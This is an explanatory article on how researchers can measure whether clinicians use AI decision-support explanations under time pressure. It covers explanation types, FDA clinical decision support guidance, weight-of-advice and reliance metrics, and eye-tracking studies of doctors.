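# Testing whether clinicians use model explanations under time pressure

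## Model explanations and decisions made in a hurry

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice. Hospitals use it to flag drug interactions, rank possible diagnoses and estimate the risk that a patient will get worse. Some of this software uses statistical models too complex for any clinician to follow line by line, so developers often add an explanation. An explanation is anything on the screen meant to show why the model gave its advice. Researchers can test whether clinicians use these explanations, and whether they still do when they have little time.

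In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old man arrives at a busy emergency department after a convulsion at home, drowsy but breathing well. When his blood results arrive, an alert on the doctor's screen shows a 38% risk of sepsis and lists a lactate of 5.2 mmol/L, a heart rate of 124 and a white cell count of 14,800 per microlitre. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and doctors try to treat it early. A nurse is waiting for this doctor's order on another patient, and the doctor has perhaps five seconds for the alert.

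A doctor who reads only the 38% may well start antibiotics. One who also reads the list may remember that a convulsion can temporarily raise all three values without any infection, and may examine the man again and repeat the lactate before starting treatment. Infection would still be possible, since a brain infection can itself cause a convulsion.

### Advice and explanation

The 38% is the advice, meaning the model's output, which in other products is a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. The list is the explanation. Both appear in one box, so a change in what doctors do after an alert could come from either. If a hospital finds that doctors who get the alert give antibiotics sooner than doctors who do not, it has learned about the alert as a whole, but the number alone might have had the same effect. Testing the list's effect requires showing doctors the same number with and without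 the list, and many studies never make that comparison.

The list is an example of feature attribution, an explanation that lists how much each input pushed the model's output up or down. A common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which takes from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players. It starts from the model's average output over a reference group of patients. It then works out how the expected output shifts as each of this patient's values becomes known, and averages that shift over every order in which the values could become known. The contributions add up to the prediction:

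output for this patient = average output + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

For risk models, the contributions are often added in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the risk. Suppose the starting point is a risk of 4%, or −3.18 in log-odds. If lactate contributes +1.5, heart rate +0.8, white cell count +0.6 and the patient's young age −0.2, the total is −0.48, which is a risk of 38%.

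A doctor can read three familiar names in a second or two. Interpreting their contributions takes longer, because they are relative to the reference group and describe how the model calculated its score, not what caused the illness. A large contribution from lactate means that the score depends heavily on lactate, but it doesn't show whether infection raised the lactate, which is what the doctor needs to know about the man with the convulsion.

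Other products show similar past cases. The screen might show the five earlier patients whose records most resemble the current patient's, four of whom turned out to have sepsis. Doctors are used to reasoning from past patients, so they need little training to use this format, but they have to read a lot to check whether the patients are alike in the respect that matters. If the current patient has had a convulsion and none of the five had, the resemblance is of little use.

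A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the model's output, such as "the alert would not have fired if the lactate had been below 2.5." It is only one sentence long, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the model's threshold for a treatment target, even though lowering the lactate would not cure an infection.

Image highlights are a common form of explanation for models that analyse scans. On a chest X-ray, a coloured patch marks the region that most influenced a prediction of pneumonia. The radiologist can see at once where to look, but still has to study the lung there and decide whether the shadow is pneumonia, fluid or nothing.

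Language models can write the explanation as text, such as a few sentences linking a patient's raised lactate and fast heart rate to a probable infection. This reads like a colleague's note, and clinicians need no training to understand it, but it takes longer to read than a bar chart. A language model can also produce a fluent clinical rationale that has little to do with how the score was produced. The only way to check the rationale is to go back to the patient's record, which a rushed doctor is likely to skip.

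### Where the hurry comes from

Clinicians are under time pressure when they have less time than they would otherwise take. Sometimes the cause is a hard deadline. Doctors generally give clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke only within a few hours of the first symptoms, and some hospitals set targets for how soon a patient must leave the emergency department. The clinician knows roughly how much time remains and can plan around it. As time runs out, people skip whatever looks optional, including an explanation printed in smaller type under a recommendation.

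When a patient is deteriorating, nobody knows how much time there is. The doctor is busy watching and treating the patient, and the screen may be across the room, with a nurse reading the score aloud. In that case the doctor, who has to make the decision, never sees the explanation, however well it is laid out. The readings behind the explanation may also be out of date by the time anyone looks.

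Competing work is a less dramatic and probably more common source of time pressure. The decision itself has no deadline, so a doctor with nine other patients could spend a full minute on the list of factors, but that would leave less time for the others, and an interruption may cut the minute short anyway. Alerts also repeat, and a doctor who has dismissed a dozen in one shift may stop opening the details and may keep the habit on a quiet night when there is time to read.

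### Two expectations

Developers add explanations partly because they hope clinicians will use them to catch wrong advice. For example, a doctor might see that a patient's risk score rests on lactate, know another reason for the high lactate, and discount the score. If the next patient has a fever and a productive cough, the same explanation fits and the doctor acts on the score. Reliance here means following the model's advice, as measured by behaviour. If explanations worked as hoped, reliance would become more selective, so over-reliance (following wrong advice) would fall and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) would not rise. Clinicians often tell researchers that they want explanations, and it is reasonable to want them for this purpose.

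The rival expectation is that little of this happens when doctors are short of time. They may skip the list altogether and decide as they would have without it. Or they may glance at it, see that it gives medical-looking reasons, and trust the number more. Lactate, heart rate and white cells are what anyone would expect to see on a sepsis alert. A doctor who only glanced at them would find the alert for the man with the convulsion more convincing, when a full reading would have cast doubt on it. Doctors would then follow the model's advice more often whether it was right or wrong, which would look like a success in a study that counted only how often they followed it.

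Whether an explanation helps a hurried clinician depends largely on how much thought it takes to catch an error. A clinician can read the word "lactate" in a moment, but connecting it with the convulsion takes medical knowledge and a little more time. If clinicians under time pressure read the explanation without thinking it through, one that helps in a quiet office could do harm in an emergency department.

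### The review criterion in US law

In the United States, this question bears on which software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, including software, but the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29, explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The guidance is not binding, but developers use it in their planning.

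Software falls outside the definition only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
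4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

A model that reads X-rays fails the first of these criteria, however good its highlights are. For software that works from the patient's record, the fourth is often the hard one to meet. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the algorithm's logic and the data behind it in plain language, report how well it did in validation, and show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing inputs. Much of this concerns the model in general, but explanations of single recommendations also count. In one of the agency's examples, software lists follow-up options after a routine mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the agency assumes the clinician has enough time and training,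 but the software still fails the fourth criterion, in part because the clinician cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

Software used in urgent situations can fail the criterion even when it discloses everything. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system, which it says is stronger in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. The only work it cites in support is a 2004 paper by M.L. Cummings from an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference, which is weak evidence for a claim about doctors and nurses. The agency's examples of regulated devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alert. The alert in the emergency department would therefore be a device, and on this reading a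 clearer list of factors would not change that.

Hospitals can still use such software when it counts as a device, but the FDA then oversees it. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* that the FDA had cleared its sepsis-flagging product through the 510(k) premarket notification route.

The FDA took much the same view of urgent decisions in its previous guidance, issued in September 2022, but tied it to two criteria. In a webinar that October, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), officials explained that time-critical software failed the third criterion and also the fourth, since a professional was unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Some critics objected to the time limit under the third criterion because the statute does not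 mention time, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In the 2026 guidance, the agency dropped time from its reading of the third criterion and discussed it at greater length under the fourth. At a town hall in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that urgency is "now only a consideration for criterion four".

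Covington concluded that the overall approach to time-critical software remains the same. That is fair for sepsis alerts, but the change matters more for some risk scores. Under the 2022 reading, software that gave one specific output failed the third criterion for that reason alone. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements where only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, so the time available for review can alone determine whether the requirements are enforced. At the town hall, the agency said that a score predicting future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify, but that the same score for the next 24 hours cannot, because the clinician would not have enough time to consider its basis.

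The FDA defines "time-critical" only loosely. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether the agency had a number of hours or days in mind. According to the FDA's transcript, Brendan O'Leary, an official, answered that there was no single cut-off because it depends on the clinical condition and the place in the health system. The FDA's answers in 2026 were similar. It said that some predictions of harm within 24 hours may still pass, and that neither an acute care setting nor an intensive care patient is enough to make a product time-critical. Yet the FDA also counts a product as time-critical if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, though many clinicians would not think that decision has to be made within minutes. The National Law Review observed that the term could cover many health care contexts.

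The FDA also has not said how a developer could show that clinicians can carry out the review. The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product could meet it even if few clinicians opened the explanation. The agency notes that some developers may need usability testing. When asked at the town hall what evidence would be suitable, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said the agency has no specific recommendations but may ask for test results when a product's status is in question.

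## Defining and measuring an explanation's effect on a decision

The FDA leaves developers to find their own evidence that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. Anyone collecting it must first define what it means to use an explanation. It could mean that the clinician had the list of factors on the screen, looked at it, found it helpful, or changed an order because of it. Each of these needs a different measurement.

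### From the screen to the patient

For an explanation to improve a decision, several things have to happen in order. The software has to offer an explanation and show it on the screen before the doctor decides, which is called exposure. The doctor then has to look at it and understand it. After that, the decision has to change, and the new decision has to be better than the one the doctor would have made without the explanation. Health informatics has a similar model for information systems in general. Coiera's *Assessing Technology Success and Failure* separates the benefits and costs that arise at each stage between a user's first interaction with a system and the real-world outcome, and assigns each stage a probability and a value.

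Suppose a hospital's sepsis software issues 1,000 alerts, each with a list of factors that explains it. In 700 cases, the list appears before the doctor has ordered anything. Doctors look at 350 of those lists and understand 210. The lists change 42 decisions, 30 for the better and 12 for the worse, for a net gain of 18 better decisions. The developer could truthfully report that doctors looked at half of the explanations that reached them in time, but readers couldn't calculate the net gain from that figure.

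Clinicians may not open information that is available to them, and opening it may not change how they manage a patient. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* (Bowden and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 22 studies of shared records that let emergency and out-of-hours clinicians see a patient's history. In one study, clinicians at participating English centres opened a summary record in 21% of the encounters where one was available. In Scotland, over 81% of surveyed clinicians rated their system helpful or very helpful, but they reported that it had changed their management in only 20% of accesses. None of the 22 studies reported clinical outcomes.

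Looking at an explanation doesn't guarantee that it influences the decision. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found no strong correlation between doctors' gaze and how far the advice moved their prescriptions, though with 19 doctors they could easily have missed one. People's opinions are no better a guide to an explanation's influence. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), the 32 doctors remembered trusting the system with explanations more (a median of 7 out of 10, against 4) but gave its advice no more weight. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system used its explanations somewhat more often, but their answers accounted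 for only about 7% of the variation in use. Even so, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that most evaluations of explanations measure understanding, trust and performance, and the first two come before any decision.

A changed decision may also be a worse one. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* recommends measuring whether decisions change rather than whether they are appropriate, partly because change is easier to measure. Judging appropriateness does require a standard for what was right for the patient. But in the sepsis example, measuring only change would give 42, the sum of 30 useful changes and 12 harmful ones.

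A better decision may not improve the patient's outcome. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient recovering from septic shock who, a model predicts, will need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The patient looks well, the nurses already record vital signs every hour, and the team has nothing useful to add. Even when there is something to do, teams may carry it out differently. Explanations have little effect on any of this, so a test of them usually can't reasonably measure anything beyond the quality of the decision.

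### What counts as use

A clinician uses an explanation if the decision would have differed had the explanation been absent or different. Suppose a doctor sees the 38% and the list of factors for the man with the convulsion, and repeats the lactate before starting antibiotics. She used the list if she would have ordered antibiotics at once after seeing the 38% alone, but not if she would have repeated the lactate anyway, however carefully she read the list. The definition also covers bad uses, such as when a doctor glances at three familiar names on the list and orders antibiotics that he would otherwise have held back.

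Researchers cannot observe the same decision made both with and without an explanation. Showing a doctor the same alert again without the explanation would not help, because she would remember the explanation. Researchers therefore decide at random who sees the explanation and compare averages over many decisions.

Testing an "absent" explanation and testing a "different" one require different comparison groups. Removing the list shows the effect of having one. Keeping the 38% but listing another patient's factors shows whether the contents matter. If doctors make the same decisions with the real list and the wrong one, the real list is at most reassuring them by its presence.

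Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Colouring the words that had most influenced the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Colouring random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so the intervals overlapped. If researchers had compared only real colouring with no colouring, they would have attributed the whole gain to the model's reasons, even though random colouring gave people most of the same gain.

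An explanation can also change individual decisions without changing the average. Suppose the list leads 10 doctors in 100 to start antibiotics they would have withheld, and another 10 to withhold antibiotics they would have started. The antibiotic rate stays the same, although 20 doctors used the list. Even a very good explanation could have this effect if it led doctors to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. A difference between the averages is evidence that some clinicians used the explanation, but the lack of a difference doesn't show that nobody did. Analysing correct and wrong advice separately reveals much of what the overall average hides.

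Guo and Hullman's group also proved that an ideal reasoner who already had the patient's data and the model's output would learn nothing from an explanation, because software computes the explanation from those two things. Any benefit must come from helping people overcome human limits in using information they already have. Clinicians with little time will have taken in the least of that information, so in principle they have the most to gain, but reading the explanation takes up some of their limited time. The theorem does not show which effect is larger.

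### The effect under a deadline

Let the outcome be any score for a decision, such as 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. For clinicians working to a deadline,

effect of the explanation = mean outcome with advice plus explanation − mean outcome with advice alone

Both groups have the same deadline and see the same advice. Guo and colleagues call this kind of difference the behavioural value of explanation. This value can be negative. When people judged whether beer reviews were positive, showing them explanations for both possible answers lowered their accuracy by 2 points.

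The score can penalise some errors more than others. In the same paper's biopsy example, the doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds none, and a fixed amount in between for not doing a biopsy. A sepsis study could likewise penalise a missed infection more than an unnecessary dose of antibiotics. Researchers should choose the score before seeing the results, since an explanation that makes doctors more cautious can raise one score and lower another.

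To find what time pressure does to the explanation's effect, researchers need the same difference without a deadline:

effect of time pressure on the explanation's effect = (difference with a deadline) − (difference without one)

In this invented example, the outcome is the percentage of correct decisions.

| | Advice alone | Advice plus explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
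| No deadline | 76% | 82% | +6 points |
| Deadline | 70% | 71% | +1 point |

The deadline reduces the explanation's effect by 5 points, because accuracy falls by 11 points with the explanation, from 82% to 71%, but by only 6 points with advice alone. A researcher who tested only the two groups with explanations would see the 11-point fall and might conclude that hurried clinicians had stopped using the explanation, even though the deadline lowers accuracy by 6 points without one.

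Studies of time pressure often lack a group that receives advice without explanations. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give to sick aliens. Under time pressure, people who got help before deciding followed wrong recommendations more than the other groups did. This difference did not appear without time pressure. Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the result reflects the combined effect of the two.

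In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts relied on the AI's prediction slightly more with a 10-second countdown, scoring 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 without the countdown. The screen showed the prediction together with example images and markings on the detected cells. Hurried experts may have relied more on the predicted percentage and ignored the images and markings.

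The 5-point reduction has its own margin of error, which is wider than the margin on either difference because it includes the random error in all four averages. Even with all four groups, a common mistake is to conclude that the deadline reduced the explanation's effect just because the effect was clear without a deadline and unclear with one.

### Weight of advice

For advice in the form of a number, such as a risk or a dose, researchers often measure how far people move towards it. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, and ask again:

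weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A doctor who first estimates a patient's risk of dying at 60%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 52% has moved 8 of a possible 20 points toward the advice. The weight given to the advice is (52 − 60) / (40 − 60) = 0.4. It would be 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it fully.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Researchers usually exclude such cases. Laxar and colleagues dropped 72 of 1,888 evaluations for this reason, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* dropped 0.67%. These exclusions are few, but in all of them the advice confirmed what the person already thought, and an explanation might still affect how confidently or quickly a clinician acts on such advice. When the first estimate is close to the advice,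 a small change can produce a large weight. A doctor who starts at 41%, sees advice of 40% and ends at 38% has a weight of 3, although the 3-point change may mean very little.

Weights below 0 or above 1 occur when someone moves away from the advice or past it. Many researchers clip them to the nearer of 0 and 1, which keeps a few extreme values from dominating the mean but discards the fact that some people reacted against the advice. Rosbach's group instead used a normalised variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

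normalised weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The measures agree as long as the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. With a first estimate of 60% and advice of 40%, they give:

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Clipped | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
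| 35% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.83 |

In the first row the doctor moved away from the advice, yet the normalised variant gives a positive score. The variant is undefined only if all three numbers are equal, but it gives odd results in the extra cases it covers. A doctor who starts at the advised 40% and moves to 45% gets 0.5, as if she had moved halfway towards the advice. Rosbach and colleagues collected the first estimates two weeks before the second, and nobody repeated the task without AI. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and the normalised variant counts that ordinary variation as reliance. A longer gap keeps people from remembering their first answer but probably increases the variation.

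People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate towards an adviser's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They found that people moved an average of 32%, 37% and 48% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low, neutral and high quality, respectively. An explanation might similarly increase the weight people give to advice by making the adviser seem competent, even if nobody has thought about the reasons.

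A mean of about 0.3 may also not describe any individual. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* relays a warning that an average weight can conceal a mixture of strategies. The doctors in Vienna whom Laxar and colleagues studied, for example, left their estimate unchanged 30% of the time and otherwise moved a median of halfway toward the advice. An explanation could persuade more doctors to consider the advice, or persuade those who already do to move further, and both effects could produce the same mean. A researcher can tell them apart by reporting the share of zero weights separately.

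None of these versions measures whether the advice improved the clinician's estimate. Moving from 60% to 52% was an improvement if an expert panel with the full record would have put the patient's risk at 35%, and a mistake if the panel would have said 75%, but the weight is 0.4 in both cases. When a study finds a greater weight of advice with an explanation than without one, the explanation has made the advice more influential, but whether that helped depends on how good the advice was.

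The measure also has the practical drawback of requiring a first estimate, which makes people think about the case before they see the advice. A doctor interrupted by an alert has often formed no estimate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed asked for a decision before showing the advice, so most of what researchers know about reliance comes from people who had already committed to an answer.

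### Following correct and wrong advice

For the many clinical decisions that are choices, such as whether to start antibiotics, researchers can count how often clinicians follow the advice, provided they have a standard for judging whether it was correct. A predicted risk of 38% is neither right nor wrong for one patient, so a study of the sepsis alert needs a rule that turns the risk into a recommendation and a later judgement on whether the patient was infected.

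The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that they reject. Clinicians rely selectively if they follow correct advice more often than wrong advice. A simple measure of selectivity is the share of correct advice they follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. For example, clinicians who follow 80% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice have a selectivity of 30 percentage points. Selectivity is zero for a clinician who accepts all advice or rejects all of it.

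Over-reliance can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. These drops are an effect of advice and do not show whether an explanation would have helped or hurt.

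Following wrong advice doesn't always mean that the advice caused the error, since the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. With a first judgement on record, a study can pick out the negative consultations, in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. Raees and Papangelis lay out all eight combinations of right and wrong first judgement, advice and final decision. In a choice between two options, these are the four in which the first judgement and the advice disagree:

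| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Clinician rightly held firm |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Advice corrected the clinician |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Clinician wrongly held firm |

Two common measures come from this table. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct after correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgements that people keep after wrong advice. An explanation can raise one while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only the influential features. They also kept correct first judgements after wrong advice less often than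 people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, with intervals from about 1% or less to 25% or more.

Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment directly counted negative consultations, in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. Of 560 estimates made with AI help, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations, and in another 29 correct advice overturned a wrong first estimate. The experts' average error in percentage points fell with AI help, even though they lost slightly more correct estimates than they gained at the 25% threshold.

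There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, and the paper concludes that time pressure made the errors more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and standard deviations of around 20 points, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the advice was right and no negative consultation was possible, so the risk after wrong advice must have been higher.

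### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

The rates at which clinicians follow correct and wrong advice are needed even if accuracy goes up, as an invented example shows. Clinicians face 400 decisions with two options each, and the advice is right in 300. Without explanations, they follow 80% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 88% and 58%. Accuracy rises from 72.5% to 76.5%, even though clinicians also follow wrong advice more often.

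| | Advice alone | Advice plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 300) | 240 | 264 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 100) | 50 | 42 |
| Correct decisions (of 400) | 290 | 306 |
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| Selectivity | 30 points | 30 points |

The explanation made clinicians 8 points more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. It did not help them tell good advice from bad, and their accuracy rose by 4 points because most of the advice was right. Reporting only the gain in accuracy would make the explanation look like a success.

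The general rule is short. Let p be the share of advice that is correct, a the rate at which clinicians follow correct advice and b the rate at which they follow wrong advice. With two options, they decide correctly when they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If the explanation changes a and b and leaves p alone, then

change in accuracy = p × (rise in a) − (1 − p) × (rise in b)

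In this example, the change in accuracy is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 6 − 2 = 4 points. If both rates rise by the same amount d, the change is (2p − 1) × d. At p = 0.5, accuracy doesn't change, because the extra wrong acceptances cancel out the extra correct ones. At p = 0.25, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 4 points. This could easily happen with alerts for an uncommon condition, many of which are false alarms.

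When p is high, an explanation that makes clinicians less selective can still raise accuracy. At p = 0.75, accuracy rises if the increase in b is less than three times the increase in a. For example, if clinicians went from following 80% of correct advice to 84%, and from 50% of wrong advice to 60%, selectivity would fall by 6 percentage points but accuracy would rise by half a point. Researchers often set p when they choose the cases, so the same change in behaviour may have the opposite effect on accuracy in a hospital whose patients differ from those cases.

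The formula weighs every error equally. If following wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the 4-point gain in the example would fall to zero. With more than two options, the formula needs another term because a clinician can reject a wrong diagnosis and choose a different wrong one.

Whether selectivity changes depends on the scale used to measure it. The difference between the rates of following correct and wrong advice stays at 30 percentage points, but the odds ratio rises from 4 to 5.3 and the ratio of the rates falls from 1.6 to about 1.5. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the results could report an improvement, no change or a decline. An advantage of the difference is that it can be used directly in the formula for accuracy.

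*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a pattern similar to the invented one. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised what the paper calls appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

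In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made the AI's mistake more obvious or easier to check. If the explanation in the invented example had lowered b by 8 points and raised a by 8, accuracy would have risen by 8 points and selectivity by 16. The accuracy gain would remain at a hospital where the advice was less reliable.

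### Counting the time

An explanation takes time to read, and that time is part of its effect on a clinician who has other patients waiting. Decision time runs from when the case and the advice are both available until the clinician commits to a decision. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reported about 80 seconds per case with or without an explanation, but the doctors in the study had no deadline. An explanation could also save time if it let a clinician confirm good advice quickly.

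The number of correct decisions per minute combines accuracy and speed. Suppose that in the invented example decisions take 50 seconds with advice alone and 60 seconds with an explanation. In half an hour, a clinician makes 36 decisions without explanations, of which about 26 are correct, or 30 with them, of which about 23 are correct. Explanations therefore raise the accuracy of each decision but lower the number of correct decisions per minute from 0.87 to 0.77. They are worth the extra time if the three additional wrong decisions made without them would do more harm than leaving six patients waiting.

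The ratio is a poor measure by itself because people can raise it by answering quickly without thinking. Someone who chose between two options by tossing a coin every five seconds would average six correct decisions a minute. Swaroop and colleagues therefore look at accuracy and response time together. They point out that following advice quickly is sensible when the advice is likely to be right but dangerous otherwise.

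When each decision has its own deadline, researchers can count how many decisions are correct when time runs out. They also have to score the late decisions, because leaving them out would favour a slow explanation by removing the hard cases on which clinicians ran out of time from its average. A late decision should get the score of whatever happens to the patient in the meantime. In the sepsis example, the patient has usually been given no antibiotics.

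## Measuring whether clinicians look at an explanation

When an explanation makes no difference to decisions, clinicians may never have looked at it, or they may have read it carefully and found no reason to change their minds. A better layout might help only in the first case. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with process measures, which record what people do between seeing a case and deciding about it. Some of these measures take up the clinician's time or attention, which is a serious drawback in a study of time pressure.

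### Eye-tracking

An eye-tracker estimates where a person is looking from camera images of their eyes. The person first looks at a series of known points so the software can match eye positions to places in view. Researchers then define regions of interest, such as a box around the risk score and another around the list of factors. For each region, the software counts fixations, the moments when the eyes hold still on one spot, and adds up the gaze time. Researchers may also record the order in which people look at the regions. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* describes pupil size as an indirect sign of mental effort, though pupils also respond to light.

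Eye-tracking suits experiments with a time limit because clinicians don't have to do anything extra once the tracker is calibrated. However, people who know their gaze is being tracked may make more effort to look at everything on the screen. The tracker also doesn't record what they notice in their peripheral vision or hear from a colleague, and it can't show whether someone looking at a list is reading it.

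### Intensive care doctors and unsafe advice

Nagendran and colleagues tested 19 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a hospital simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a large television for the AI. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses connected to a laptop in a rucksack, so they could walk around. Each assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, a researcher playing the nurse asked what doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure to give over the next hour. The doctor answered, saw the AI's recommended doses, and then confirmed or changed the prescription.

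The researchers had made up the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low. Every recommendation appeared together with four kinds of explanation: a sentence on how much better it was than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most influential inputs, and the three past cases that had most influenced the model.

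| Mean fixations (95% interval) | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 (593–814) | 962 (861–1,063) |
| Explanations | 75 (59–90) | 94 (77–111) |

Doctors fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, and the paper attributes almost all of the increase to the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, but the intervals overlap, and the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few doctors to detect a difference. The doctors may have ignored the explanations when the advice looked wrong, or consulted them somewhat more.

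After the experiment, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were. The ratings did not correlate with fixations for any of the four types. The explanations scored 3.2 overall on a scale from 0 to 4, but the past cases scored 1.4, the lowest of the four types. Yet the past cases attracted the most gaze for their size, 6.1 times what chance would predict, compared with 3.3 times for the influential inputs. The doctors may have looked at them longer because they contained a lot of text.

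For each patient, the explanations were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would spend longer on an explanation that revealed that a dose was unsafe. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, so an intensive care doctor could often have recognised the danger from the number alone. Borderline advice would have given the doctors more reason to consult the explanations. Scenarios took 5.4 minutes on average, far longer than the few seconds a doctor may have for an alert in a busy emergency department.

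### Dermatologists with and without explanations

Every doctor in the simulation saw explanations, whereas *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compared gaze with and without them. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin marks, half melanomas and half harmless moles. They did this once with only the model's diagnosis and once with an added explanation that named the visual characteristics behind the diagnosis and outlined them on the image.

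With explanations, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles diagnosed correctly) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The dermatologists also made more eye fixations with explanations.

| Mean fixations per case | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the model | 14.2 | 16.7 |
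| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with the model, whether or not they had an explanation. The explanation added about three fixations both when they agreed and when they disagreed. Any extra item on the screen would probably attract a few, and these totals don't show how many landed on the explanation. When the model was wrong, and a closer look would have been most valuable, the researchers found no significant difference between the conditions with and without an explanation.

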